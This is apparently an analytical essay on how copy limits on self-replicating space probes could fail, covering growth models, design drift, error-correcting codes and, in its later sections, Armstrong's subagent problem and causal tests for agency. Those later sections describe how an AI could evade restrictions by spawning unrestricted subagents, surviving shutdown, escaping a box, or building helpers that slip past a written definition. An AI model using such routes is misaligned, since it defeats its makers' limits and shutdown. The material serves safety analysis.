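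To use it, the makers would have to know what future versions will build, and no general method can predict this for every possible design. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, recounts a proof by Fred Cohen for computer viruses. Suppose a program S could always decide whether another program replicates. A programmer could then write a program that uses S to test itself and replicates only if S classifies it as non-replicating, so S would be wrong about this program either way. Engineers can still judge particular designs, such as a surveyor without tools, which will clearly build nothing. But any test the makers choose will misclassify some design, and a controller that knew the test could look for one.

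### Hall's two nanofactories

J. Storrs Hall, who has designed self-replicating systems for molecular-scale manufacturing, thinks that asking whether a machine can copy itself is the wrong way to judge its danger. In Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk*, he illustrates this by comparing two versions of a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds products from molecules up.

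The more capable version takes in canisters of fairly pure acetylene, perhaps with other refined chemicals. It turns them into tiny standard blocks, which Hall calls nanoblocks, and assembles the blocks into products. The simpler version takes in cassettes of ready-made nanoblocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. Both can make the same range of products.

The simpler machine would be fairly easy to make self-replicating, because a device that only puts blocks together can probably be made entirely of blocks. The capable machine would be much harder, because its lowest levels are fixed equipment for making nanoblocks. Hall estimates that it would need about 100 times as much mechanism to build that equipment too. So the simpler machine can be built by itself or by the capable one, but neither can build the capable one.

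Hall then asks which machine would be more help to a government that got hold of one of each and wanted to acquire the full technology. He says the capable one obviously would, and concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a criterion for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

The example is convincing about the risk of abuse. Stealing the capable machine gives a thief a source of nanoblocks, which a thief with only the simpler machine would still need. A copy limit would restrain only the simpler machine, because the capable one never copies itself and could build simpler machines without limit.

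The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose each simple machine uses one cassette to make one copy a day. Given a warehouse of cassettes, the number of machines would double daily, and one would become about a million in twenty days. If the capable machine makes ten cassettes a day and there is no stock, it can support at most ten new simple machines a day, however many already exist. Hall's defence is that nobody leaves such supplies lying about, since users of either machine have to buy their feedstock. That is a reason to look at the supplies, but a runaway still requires something that replicates.

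The example shows that whether a single machine can copy itself is a poor test of danger. A better test is whether all the machines together, with the parts and materials they can get, have an eigenvalue above 1. By that test, the simple machine is dangerous only when it has a supply of parts, and the capable machine is safe from runaway growth until somebody builds a machine that can build it.

### What the environment supplies

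Every replicator relies on something that it doesn't make. Von Neumann's first model of self-replication, before his cellular automaton, was a machine that picked up parts in a room and assembled them into another machine. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), he also wanted a definition that would exclude trivial cases such as the growth of crystals. The more complete the parts are, the closer a machine comes to being a trivial case, as when a robot only has to switch on a finished robot.

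Engineers are still working on the easier forms of self-replication. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), self-assembling systems were the only self-replicating hardware that existed at the time, and the self-replicating robots it lists as proposals would assemble copies from prefabricated parts. A probe working from asteroid rock would need far more equipment because it would have to make its own motors and computer chips.

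Scarce parts can limit a population more firmly than a rule about copies. If a probe carries 500 computer chips, each new machine needs one, and nothing at the destination can make more chips, there will never be more than 500 new machines. This cap works whether the machines are copies, factories or members of a cycle, because they all need chips. But it lasts only until the controller builds a chip plant, which a copy limit doesn't forbid.

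Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose using such shortages deliberately on the Moon. Their machines would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there and would come from Earth as salt. Without salt, the machines could not make their motor magnets, transparent glass or silicone plastics. A second depot, at the lunar south pole, would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid metals. Withholding either supply would stop further replication. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the central depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied, and that withholding salt would not work on Mars. It would not work on a distant probe either, for the reason Ellery gave when he turned to a counter inside each machine.

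Ellery and Eiben's strictest measure is a single central factory that makes all the robots, none of which can make another. This in effect bans building any machine that can itself build machines. In the production matrix, the robots' column contains only zeros, and since nothing builds a second factory, the largest eigenvalue is zero. The number of robots then grows no faster than one factory can build them. Ellery and Eiben point out that this rules out exponential growth. Their plan instead relies mainly on the two supply switches and a code that detects and corrects copying errors, and these leave the machines able to replicate.

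Even with unlimited parts, exponential growth is limited by space. Freitas and Merkle describe hexagonal lunar factories that feed on the ground beneath them. A factory can place new ones only against its free sides, and its neighbours close off the sixth side before it can make a sixth replica. From then on only the factories at the edge can expand, and the population grows roughly as the square of time. Probes spreading through space eventually reach a similar limit, because their number can't grow faster than the volume they have had time to reach, which increases as the cube of time. The eigenvalue therefore describes the early growth and not the final size, but the early growth is already far too much for makers who wanted ten copies.

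### The lunar factory and the division of labour

The three structures are also close to how engineers would build a self-replicating system if there were no copy limit. The best-known design dates from a NASA study in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Merkle trace it to a workshop the year before, where one group worked out how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. It would take 6,000 years if the equipment only made cells, but less than 20 if it first made more equipment.

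Six thousand plants could finish the job in one year. One plant becomes 6,000 after fewer than thirteen doublings, which would take about nineteen years if the number of plants doubled every eighteen months. The group added that the job might not require a fully autonomous machine that copies itself. A "largely automated system of diverse components" would be enough, as long as the whole system could grow exponentially.

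The leaders of the 1980 study had decided to leave out fully self-replicating systems as too controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted on including them. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed a separate team. Their proposal, which NASA published as *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), was an automated lunar factory that could make many products and also copies of itself, each able to replicate in turn. In a separate paper, Freitas (1981) described a version that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". NASA did not fund the work.

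The team planned three stages, each relying on simpler supplies than the one before. In the first, a computer with mechanical arms would assemble another computer and another set of arms from ready-made circuit cards and limb sections. In the second, it would start from individual chips, motors, bearings and gears. In the third, the arms would also build the machines that make the parts, such as a gear-making machine. Every new machine in the first stage would be a copy of its builder and count toward a copy limit, but most of what gets built in the third would not, because much of it consists of machines unlike the builder.

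Other factory designs that Freitas and Merkle survey also divide the work among different kinds of machines. Freitas's factory has three main types of production machine: chemical processors, fabricators that make parts, and assemblers that put parts together. Eric Drexler's molecular factory uses a succession of manipulators of increasing size. Hall's 1999 design has only two types. His fabricator makes single rigid parts smaller than itself, and his assembler joins parts into mechanisms that can be larger than itself. None of these machines can replicate alone, because the fabricator can't join parts and the assembler can't make them.

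The production matrix for A and B assumes that every machine has one builder, but a new assembler in Hall's factory needs both a fabricator and an assembler. If the makers credit the new assembler to the machine that finishes it, the old assembler has made a copy of itself and the limit applies. The controller can avoid the limit by using two models of assembler, each of which finishes only the other model. To test whether such a factory can grow, the makers can treat a complete set of specialists as one unit and count how many new sets each set produces. The slowest specialist determines the rate.

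Division of labour is normal engineering, so its use doesn't show the controller's motive. A controller could produce the same drawings for a plant of specialised machines whether it wanted to get round its copy limit or to save metal. To stop the evasion, an inspector would have to forbid such plants even when the motive was saving metal, and they are the most practical way to build anything complicated at another star.

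Hall also planned to change the specialists as the factory grew. He describes a series of designs, each more complex than the last but twice as fast to replicate. Each design copies itself for two generations and then builds one unit of the next. The first design takes about 100 hours to reach the second, the second takes 50 hours to reach the third, and so on, which means even an endless series would finish in about 200 hours. If each machine makes one copy per generation, two generations turn one machine into four. That is three copies per design, well within a limit of ten. Hall's example begins with a small framework, one assembly robot and a pile of parts. By the fourth stage, specialised machinery has taken over every process, and the factory can discard everything from the second stage.

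## Modified successors and limits that restart each generation

Hall's factory keeps changing its design, so a limit on copies of the current design restarts from zero every two generations. A limit on copies of "yourself" can restart even if the design never changes, because each new copy can take "yourself" to mean itself.

### What "yourself" refers to

Linguists call "yourself" an indexical, a word like "here" or "tomorrow" whose reference depends on context. Suppose the makers tell the first probe, "Make no more than two copies of yourself," and the probe copies that instruction unchanged into each new machine. In each machine, "yourself" refers to that machine. Every new machine therefore starts with a fresh allowance of two, and no machine exceeds it.

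If each machine makes two copies, generation n has 2^n machines: 1,024 in the tenth generation, about a million in the twentieth and about 137 billion in the 37th. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) puts the number of stars in the Galaxy at about 100 billion, within a factor of ten, so the 37th generation would have roughly one machine for each star. With a limit of ten copies per machine, the population reaches that size in eleven generations.

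The real spread would be slower because later probes would have to travel further to find an unvisited star, not because of the limit. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumes that stars are five light-years apart and that a probe needs 500 years to reach the next one and 500 years to replicate there. By the fourteenth generation there would be 16,384 new probes but only about 11,500 stars within the 70 light-years they could have crossed.

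A limit of one copy per machine stops the growth, since each generation then has a single new probe. But one failure ends the line. If each probe has a five percent chance of failing before it builds its copy, the line has only about a 15 percent chance of reaching the 37th generation. Makers who want a reliable mission would therefore prefer a limit of two copies, which lets the number of new probes double each generation.

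The makers might replace "yourself" with a name, so that the rule reads "make no more than two copies of the first probe". The rule now names the machine being copied, but it still applies separately to each machine that carries it, so every exact copy may make two more copies of the first probe. The makers also have to stop addressing the machine and write something like "there must never be more than two copies of the first probe". This limits the whole population, and a machine can obey it only if it knows what other machines have built.

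### Passing on a limit that is partly used up

Makers need less of that knowledge if each machine passes on only what remains of its allowance. Ellery's shortening tail works this way. In his plan for 24 rounds of two offspring, the first probe builds 48 machines, and the machines from the last round build none. If every new machine received a full tail instead, every machine would build 48, and copying would never end.

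If each machine builds two copies, a cap on generations can't set the total at ten, because there are six copies after two generations and fourteen after three. A divided allowance can set any total. Suppose the first probe has an allowance of ten. Building a copy uses one, and the probe might give the copy four of the remaining nine and keep five. The copy can then build up to four machines, or build fewer and pass on the rest. However the machines divide the allowance, they can't build more than ten in total. They don't need to contact each other, but if a probe is lost, its unused share is lost too. The scheme also depends on every new machine accepting a reduced share, which depends on how the limit passes from builder to offspring.

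### Counting distant relatives

The makers could instead limit each machine's *lineage*, meaning all its descendants, for example to ten machines. The first probe's lineage is the whole population. Before a later probe builds another, it has to check whether that lineage has already reached ten, which depends on what probes at other stars have built.

This is practical near home, because radio signals travel a hundred times faster than Kowald's probes. Neighbours five light-years apart can exchange a question and an answer in ten years, while building a probe takes 500. At 250 light-years, the exchange takes as long as building a probe. Across the Galaxy, about 100,000 light-years, it takes 200,000 years, or 200 of Kowald's generations.

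If the probes don't wait for answers, they can break the limit without any of them making a mistake. Suppose the limit is ten copies and nine exist. Two probes 250 light-years apart each check the latest reports, count nine and build a tenth, which makes eleven. To prevent this, each probe has to announce its plan and wait for every relative to reply, so one relative that never replies stops all the others from building. The probes also need a rule for which goes first when two announcements cross.

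It also matters whether the limit applies to machines ever built or to machines that exist at once. An old report of the number ever built may be too low but never too high, because that number can't fall. The number existing at once can fall, and it is harder to track because a silent machine may be dead or may just have a broken transmitter. If the others replace one that still works, they may exceed the limit. If they keep counting dead machines, they may eventually be unable to build any more. "At once" is also ambiguous over such distances. By special relativity, an observer moving at one percent of the speed of light can disagree by about 1,000 years with a stationary one about which events at opposite ends of the Galaxy are simultaneous. The makers would have to name a standard clock, such as one at rest relative to their own star.

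Some safeguards conflict with each other. Ellery and Eiben propose that their lunar machines should receive messages but not send any to one another, so that they can't pool their computing power. These machines couldn't report how many copies they had made. Software agents can report almost instantly. But Arbel and colleagues point out that they can also copy, split, merge and vanish at will, so a count of the agents running at once soon goes out of date.

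| Limit | What it allows | What a probe must know before it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies per machine | 137 billion machines in the 37th generation, and no end | How many it has built itself |
| Two copies per machine for three generations | 14 copies | Its own generation |
| An allowance of ten, divided among descendants | Ten copies | Its own remaining share |
| Ten copies ever, anywhere | Ten copies | Every copy that any relative has built or started |
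| Ten copies at once, anywhere | Ten at a time, with no limit on replacements | The same, and which relatives still exist |

All five rows assume that every new machine counts as a copy. The controller can also change the design.

### Comparing with the parent or with the founder

In the 1,000-page example, suppose that a machine counts as a copy if it shares at least 950 pages with the original. A successor that shares 940 doesn't count. What the controller has to do next depends on which machine the makers treat as the original.

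If the probes always compare new machines with the *founder*, the first probe, one redesign is enough to escape the limit. Exact copies of the successor that shares 940 pages with the founder also share only 940 pages with it, so none of them counts. Gradual change has the same result. If each generation changes two percent of the design, the first shares 98 percent with the founder, the second 96 percent and the third 94 percent, so probes no longer count from the third generation on.

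Comparing each machine with its parent stops gradual change from helping the controller, since a machine that shares 98 percent of its builder's design always counts as a copy. But the controller can still avoid the limit by changing six percent of the design in every generation, as with the lengthening frames in the production cycle. The comparison also counts machines that few people would call copies of the first probe. After 35 generations of two percent changes, a machine shares 0.98^35, or about 49 percent, of the founder's design. That figure assumes that the changes fall at random, sometimes on pages that earlier generations had already rewritten. If each generation rewrote 20 pages that no earlier generation had changed, only 300 of the original 1,000 would be left.

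Counting a machine as a copy if it resembles either its parent or the founder doesn't solve this. The founder can start a cycle in which machines of two new designs build each other. If each design differs from the other and from the founder by more than five percent, no machine in the cycle counts as a copy.

The comparison that is stricter for a copy limit is the looser one when the makers use similarity as a condition on what a probe may build. A rule that every new machine must be at least 95 percent similar to the founder stops the two percent drift at the third generation, while a rule that compares each machine with its parent allows all 35 generations and more. Makers therefore can't assume that the comparison they pick for a copy limit also suits a rule against redesign.

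### Where to draw the line

Small steps that add up to a large change are an old problem in philosophy, known as the sorites paradox after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. Repeat the step often enough and a single grain should still be a heap. For probes, the argument goes like this:

1. A machine with the founder's exact design is a copy of the founder.
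2. If a machine is a copy of the founder, so is a machine whose design differs from it by one page.
3. So a machine that shares no pages with the founder is a copy of the founder.

Comparing each machine with its parent, and counting every copy of a copy as a copy of the founder, means accepting step 2 and therefore the conclusion. A fixed threshold makes step 2 fail at one point. With a threshold of 950 shared pages, the machine with 950 is a copy and the machine with 949 is not, although they differ by a single page, like any other two neighbours in the series. Nothing about the machines makes 950 a better threshold than 940 or 960.

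A voting age of eighteen is arbitrary, but it works because nobody can choose their date of birth. The controller, however, chooses the design, and under the makers' formula it gains by choosing one just past the line.

Partial counting would remove the cutoff. If a machine that shares 94 percent of the founder's design counts as 0.94 of a copy, the controller gains almost nothing by going from 95 to 94 percent. But sixteen excavators that each share 600 pages then count as 9.6 copies and use up nearly the whole allowance of ten. Once the allowance is gone, a machine with similarity s still adds one point for its survey and incurs a penalty of 10s points, so any machine that shares less than a tenth of the design is worth building. Partial counting makes the controller move further from the founder's design, which is harder, but it doesn't remove the incentive to build modified machines.

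### Repair, wear and local materials

Most changes in a probe would have nothing to do with the limit. Probes break and need repair, engineers improve designs, and materials differ from one asteroid to the next. Even machines built from the same blueprint differ. Ellery and Eiben want to fix the settings of their machines' neural networks in advance, so that the machines can't learn anything unplanned. But they concede that analogue circuits vary in manufacture and need individual adjustment, a conflict they call a "quandary".

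The difference between code and machine in Doubrovinski's test helps to separate repairs from redesigns. If a probe replaces a broken steel arm with an aluminium one, its offspring still get steel arms, but if it edits the tape to specify aluminium, all later generations get aluminium arms. The makers could therefore compare only the tapes, which would let probes repair themselves freely without loosening the limit.

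Precision is an exception, because a machine can pass on its inaccuracy without any change to the tape. Kowald compares probes with ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, including those of new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their errors settle at a stable level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Similarly, a worn cutting tool makes a slightly worse cutting tool, and Kowald notes that this happens without a single bit changing in the probe's computers.

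In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95 percent as well as the one before, and replication fails once performance falls to ten percent of the founder's. That happens after 45 generations, eight generations too late to prevent the 137 billion. If the makers count a machine as a copy only when it performs at least 95 percent as well as the founder, the limit stops applying much earlier. The second generation works only 90 percent as well as the founder, so its machines no longer count as copies, although nobody has redesigned them. In response to the worry about wear, Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that precise measurement and calibration could keep later generations accurate. Kowald doesn't deny that this is possible, but he thinks designers would not bother, since extra accuracy slows replication and they would be long dead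 before the distant probes failed.

### Copying errors

Errors in the tape itself can take a population out of the limit's reach. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider mutants that no longer recognise the founder's type as their own kind and consume it as raw material. With x probes of the original type and y mutants, their model is

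dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The original probes multiply at rate α, lose members to the mutants at rate β and turn into mutants at a small rate B. The mutants grow by consuming the originals at rate δ, break down at rate γ and multiply on ordinary raw material at rate A. Earlier work left out this last term, so its mutants could live only on other probes.

With the example values α = 1, β = 0.5 and B = 0.01, the original type declines whenever there are two or more mutants. The mutants, with A = 0.95 and γ = 0.2, keep growing when they have nothing left to consume. The original type dies out, and the mutants spread about as fast as it would have. If a limit applied to copies of the founder existing at once, the number it counted would then fall to zero while the population was still growing exponentially.

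Chen and colleagues also discuss defining "self" as a neighbourhood in the space of possible designs, so that small mutations are acceptable, and adding code that disables any new probe outside it. A copy limit has the opposite effect, because it leaves machines outside the neighbourhood free to multiply. They advise against the disabling code because, if the probe's ability to recognise its own kind is tied to its ability to gather material, one mutation is more likely to affect both and might produce mutants that feed only on the original probes. Their advice is for designers who want the probes to spread. Makers who want ten copies would weigh the risk differently, because they want the population to stop growing.

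Researchers disagree about how often such errors would happen. Wiley estimates that exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single cancer. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) rejects the comparison because each probe would have many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. The objection is sound, since the number of errors depends on how many bits the probes copy and how often a copied bit is wrong, and the number of replications gives neither.

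### What error-correcting codes can protect

An *error-correcting code* adds extra bits to a message so that a reader can find and repair errors. The simplest method stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote, so 101 is corrected to 111. A Hamming code takes less space, storing four bits of data with three check bits that each cover a different group of bits. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Other codes repair runs of neighbouring errors, and spacecraft already use codes nested inside one another.

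Ellery and Eiben would use several layers of such codes, plus spare copies of the whole design, to stop their lunar machines from evolving. They note that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion and say that one in 10^15 would be desirable for a population of up to a million. If a design has a billion bits, a million copies at that rate contain about one wrong bit in total, and a hundred billion copies contain about 100,000. Further layers could reduce this with modest extra resources, since resources grow linearly while errors fall exponentially.

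Some bits matter more than others. In binary, two is 10 and three is 11, so a single flipped bit can turn a limit of two copies per machine into a limit of three. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, suggests stronger coding for critical instructions such as the number of offspring. He also points out that the design has to survive only 23 generations of copying for the probes to cross the Galaxy, and argues that codes can suppress mutation to any degree the designers want. Ellery and Eiben were more cautious in an earlier paper, where they allowed that such codes might have slowed evolution rather than halted it. The two positions are compatible, since an error rate can be made arbitrarily low without reaching zero.

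Error-correcting codes do not prevent deliberate changes to the design. If a controller edits the design and encodes the edited version, every check bit matches. The decoder looks for the valid message nearest to the one it received, and the edited design is as valid as the original, so the codes then protect it just as they protected the original. They also preserve the word "yourself" in the copy limit, which gives every machine a fresh allowance.

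To guard against mutation, Wiley proposes a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole design, which would make any altered machine fail at birth. If each builder recalculates the number, the checksum has the same weakness as the codes. If every new machine instead compares its design with the founder's number, deliberate changes also fail, including harmless ones such as a switch from steel to aluminium. A builder can still avoid the check by leaving the comparison out of the new machine. Wiley also expects an advanced probe to recognise severely abnormal offspring, but here the inspecting probe is the one that made the change.

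Ellery has a sturdier way to fix the instructions in place, by weaving them into *core rope memory*. In this read-only store, a wire through a magnetic ring stands for a one and a wire around it stands for a zero. A controller can't overwrite its own rope with a command, but it also makes the next machine's rope and can thread those wires differently.

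## Subagents: handing the task to another agent

A controller can get more machines by passing the job to another agent, without building any itself or changing its own design. A rule about what the controller may copy does not bind that agent.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the general problem in 2015 in *The subagent problem is really hard*. His first example was switching off an AI. Engineers can easily install an off button, and he thought they could also motivate the AI to let somebody press it. But if the AI has already created a subagent to continue its task, switching off the original achieves little.

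An AI can use subagents to get around many other restrictions too. Suppose an AI has to prove as many theorems as it can with at most a million computing cycles. If writing and starting a subagent takes 10,000 cycles, the AI can create one with the same aim and no limit on cycles, and still have 990,000 of its own cycles left. Armstrong makes the same point about energy use. He also considers an AI that its makers keep in a box and use only to answer questions, which can stay in the box while it plots to create an unboxed copy. Even an AI that aims only for a good enough result can achieve it by building another AI that aims for the best possible one.

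Unlike a cap on cycles, which at least counts the work of creating a subagent, a copy limit counts nothing unless the subagent is a copy. The probe's controller could build a subagent of a different design with the goal U = S, which would then build a million probes while the controller's own C stayed at zero. The controller would also have no reason to stop the subagent later. Armstrong points out that an AI may want to shut itself down without wanting the same for its subagents.

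### Defining a subagent

The makers could forbid the controller to create subagents, or add the subagents' copies to C. Either rule needs a definition of a subagent, which Armstrong thinks is almost impossible to give. He asks whether a corporation would count, or an employee, or a person whom the AI has seduced. A thousand pieces of code on different computers, occasionally exchanging messages, might be one subagent or none. Water running through a pile of rocks could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through humanity could make everyone who holds it the AI's subagent. The probe's controller could do something similar by broadcasting arguments for filling the Galaxy with probes. If the arguments convinced settlers at a nearby star, the settlers would do all the building.

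Armstrong's best idea was to recognise subagents by the way they plan and react. An intelligence that plans will respond to chance events, so an event that should have had large consequences has small ones. For example, it will divert a meteor heading for Earth. An inspector could look for places where chance events have smaller effects than physics alone would predict.

Armstrong saw two ways for this to fail. Once the makers have written the definition down, the AI can program its subagents not to react in the way the definition describes. For example, a helper at an asteroid mine could let small meteors hit it and accept the occasional loss. The test also assumes that nobody else is interfering. Armstrong imagines an alien on the asteroid that will reorganise the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth. The signs of planning would then appear exactly when there was no subagent,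 so the test would give the wrong answer every time.

Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis* (January 2016) tries a test for subagents based on information. An AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others forever. Clippy will be asleep when somebody announces the right door, but it can program a simple robot beforehand. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds one time in a hundred, and one that listens to the announcement succeeds every time. The difference could serve as a scale of agency, from a random choice at the bottom to Clippy controlling the robot directly at the top.

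Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to see where the guard is standing, and an unarmed one has to bargain. All three might reach the doors, but they need very different amounts of information, so force can substitute for intelligence. Launching many probes can have the same effect. A helper that scatters a thousand seed factories at random uses no more information than the robot that guesses, and if one site in a hundred has the right metals, about ten factories will succeed. Armstrong expected the idea to fail "without something more".

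*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) has a similar starting point but a more modest aim. It proposes that every agent must irreversibly change the information it receives, and that the way it does so must adapt over time. If that is right, a ban on all machines that meet the condition would cover every agent, but also many harmless machines. It would still permit the scattered factories, which multiply without being agents.

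### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. It slips the wrong way on the ice one time in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right wins the cheese 70 percent of the time and going left 30 percent. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

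In the second step of the full procedure, the experimenter cuts the link between the system's actions and their effects, and checks whether the system stops adapting. If the mouse's movements no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. A system that kept adapting would be doing so for some reason other than the effects of its actions.

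The makers of a helper factory that builds probes could apply this test by arranging for all new probes to fail on arrival and giving the factory that information. If the factory runs a fixed program, it keeps building, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater somebody has rewired to cool the room, because the existing thermostat doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

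This is useful for a copy limit because the fixed factory and the controller that designed it then form one agent, and the factory's products count as that agent's work. But the controller also has a creation process, which leads back to the makers. If the limit covers the whole chain, every probe the makers launch themselves counts against the allowance. The makers would have to specify where the chain stops, because the causal test does not.

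The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues also merges agents that share a goal. They show this with a person and a robot that work for the same payoff, and they treat it as an error to fix in later work. For the probe, this merging could be an advantage. If the subagent and the controller both care about S, the algorithm counts them as one agent, so a limit on what "this agent" copies covers them both. But a rule against creating other agents would have no effect, since the algorithm would find only one. The controller could also recruit helpers with different aims. The algorithm would count a settlement that builds probes in exchange for refined metal, and doesn't care about surveys, as a separate agent.

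### Frames and degrees

The result of the causal test depends on which variables the inspector chooses to include, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on such choices. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Whether a system has each of these properties depends on an observer's prior choices, which they collectively call a frame. An observer can treat a person wielding a stick as one system or two, and can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees.

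Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. It still allows some frames to be better than others, since an observer can prefer the one that best predicts what the system will do. But it is a problem for a rule against subagents, because the makers have to fix the frame before launch, and the controller then designs its helpers knowing what that frame is.

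Agency could also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal test gives only a yes or a no. It also gives different answers for the same mouse depending on whether the diagram has separate variables for the rules behind each event. Their measure scores how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some level of skill than by guessing at random. With two options, random behaviour scores 0 and perfect pursuit scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19.

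A helper that builds a probe four times out of five, and a shovel otherwise, would also score 0.19, so a ban on helpers scoring above 0.2 would still allow it. The score also falls when the goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the score for the intended goal dropped, because doing well had become weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, a helper on an asteroid so rich that almost any behaviour produces probes would score very low. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a low score may only mean that the inspector measured the wrong variables.

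Other definitions help even less. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five elements that every agent needs, including a standing intent and the ability to revise its behaviour after feedback. It calls a system without all five a "delegated system", so a controller could delegate the building to a system that gets no feedback, and that system would not count as an agent. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical theory, uses "subagent" differently, to mean either an agent that faces the same situation with fewer options or one member of a team. A probe that obeys its copy limit is then a subagent of the same probe without the limit, but this does not help decide whether the machines it builds are subagents.

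Armstrong's general objection, in a 2016 analysis, is that an imperfect definition of a subagent gives the AI a reason to create an agent that falls just outside it. He applies this to a rule that nothing may carry on the AI's work after the AI has stopped. The AI could then build powerful subagents that carefully undo their own influence if anyone destroys the AI. Similarly, a controller could build helpers that multiply while it sends them a signal and dismantle everything when the signal ends. These helpers would pass any test of whether they could carry on without the controller.

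He therefore looks beyond definitions to four things the makers might control: whether subagents exist, whether the AI can create them, how much influence they have, and how independent they are. Limiting their influence leads to impact penalties, but *Subagents and impact measures* shows that subagents can get around those too.

### What it means to cause a copy

The makers could also write the rule without mentioning agents and count every copy the controller *causes*. The rule would then cover copies made through a paid contractor, a persuaded settler or a subagent. But "cause" can mean at least three things. The controller might make the copy with its own equipment. It might act in a way without which the copy would not exist, which lawyers call but-for causation. Or it might act *because* doing so would lead to copies. Kenton and colleagues' causal test separates the last two, since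 under that test a system is trying to bring about an effect only if it would behave differently without that effect.

| What the controller does | Makes the copies? | Would fewer copies exist if it had acted differently? | Would it have acted differently if no copies resulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds ten probes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays a settlement to build a hundred | No | Yes | Yes |
| Persuades settlers that they need probes | No | Yes | Yes |
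| Leaves its design files unlocked, and settlers use them | No | Yes | Only if it left them unlocked for that reason |
| Publishes its star maps, which help others to place their own probes | No | Probably | No |
| Does not destroy a rival's replicators | No | Yes, if it could have destroyed them | Usually no |

A rule that counts only what the controller makes allows five of the six rows. The but-for test counts all six, including the star maps, which are the purpose of the mission. The test is especially dangerous in the last row, because a controller that loses points for every copy it could have prevented has a reason to sabotage other people's machines, and perhaps to attack anyone who might build one.

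The but-for test also misses some cases it should catch. Suppose the controller pays two settlements, each ready to build the same hundred probes if the other doesn't. Without the first payment, the second settlement would have built them, and vice versa, so neither payment made a difference when judged alone. The makers therefore have to compare whole plans, which requires them to say what the controller would otherwise have done.

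A test based on the controller's reasons handles these two payments correctly and does not flag the star maps. It can also expose influence that is hard to see from outside. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends online content and might push users towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for a simulated user's clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing real users. Kenton and colleagues show that if the simulation is built from data on past users, as it usually is, the system's choices still depend on how real people respond to its recommendations. A controller that tuned its broadcasts to whatever made settlers build probes would fail the test for the same reason.

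But a copy that the controller merely foresaw takes as much metal as one that it wanted. The controller could also adopt a fixed rule, such as publishing its full design at every star. It would then publish whether or not anybody used the design, so only its choice of the rule would depend on the copies. The makers would have to examine that choice, which may lie thousands of years in the past.

Omissions cause the most trouble. Leaving files unlocked looks like an omission if they are normally unlocked, but like an act if the controller first had to remove a lock. If the rule ignores omissions, the controller can arrange matters in advance so that copies get made without its doing anything more. But if the rule counts every omission, even a survey probe would have to police other people's copying. The makers might hold the controller responsible only for its own designs and equipment, but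 then the limit wouldn't cover probes that settlers designed themselves, even if the controller had persuaded them to do it.

### When delegation pays

Whether the controller uses any of these routes depends on its score. Delegation pays when the gain exceeds the cost of building or recruiting the other agent plus the expected loss if that agent goes its own way. Take the makers' objective, under which ten copies earn ten points. Suppose a subagent takes the material for two copies, which leaves eight points, and adds 100 if it stays faithful. If it turns on the controller, assume that the controller loses everything. With probability q of that happening,

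expected score = (1 − q) × 108

This is more than 10 whenever q is below about 0.91, so the controller would accept a 90 percent chance of losing everything. With a limit of a thousand copies and the same subagent, it would delegate only if q were below about 0.09. A tight limit leaves the controller with little to lose, so an unreliable subagent becomes more attractive.

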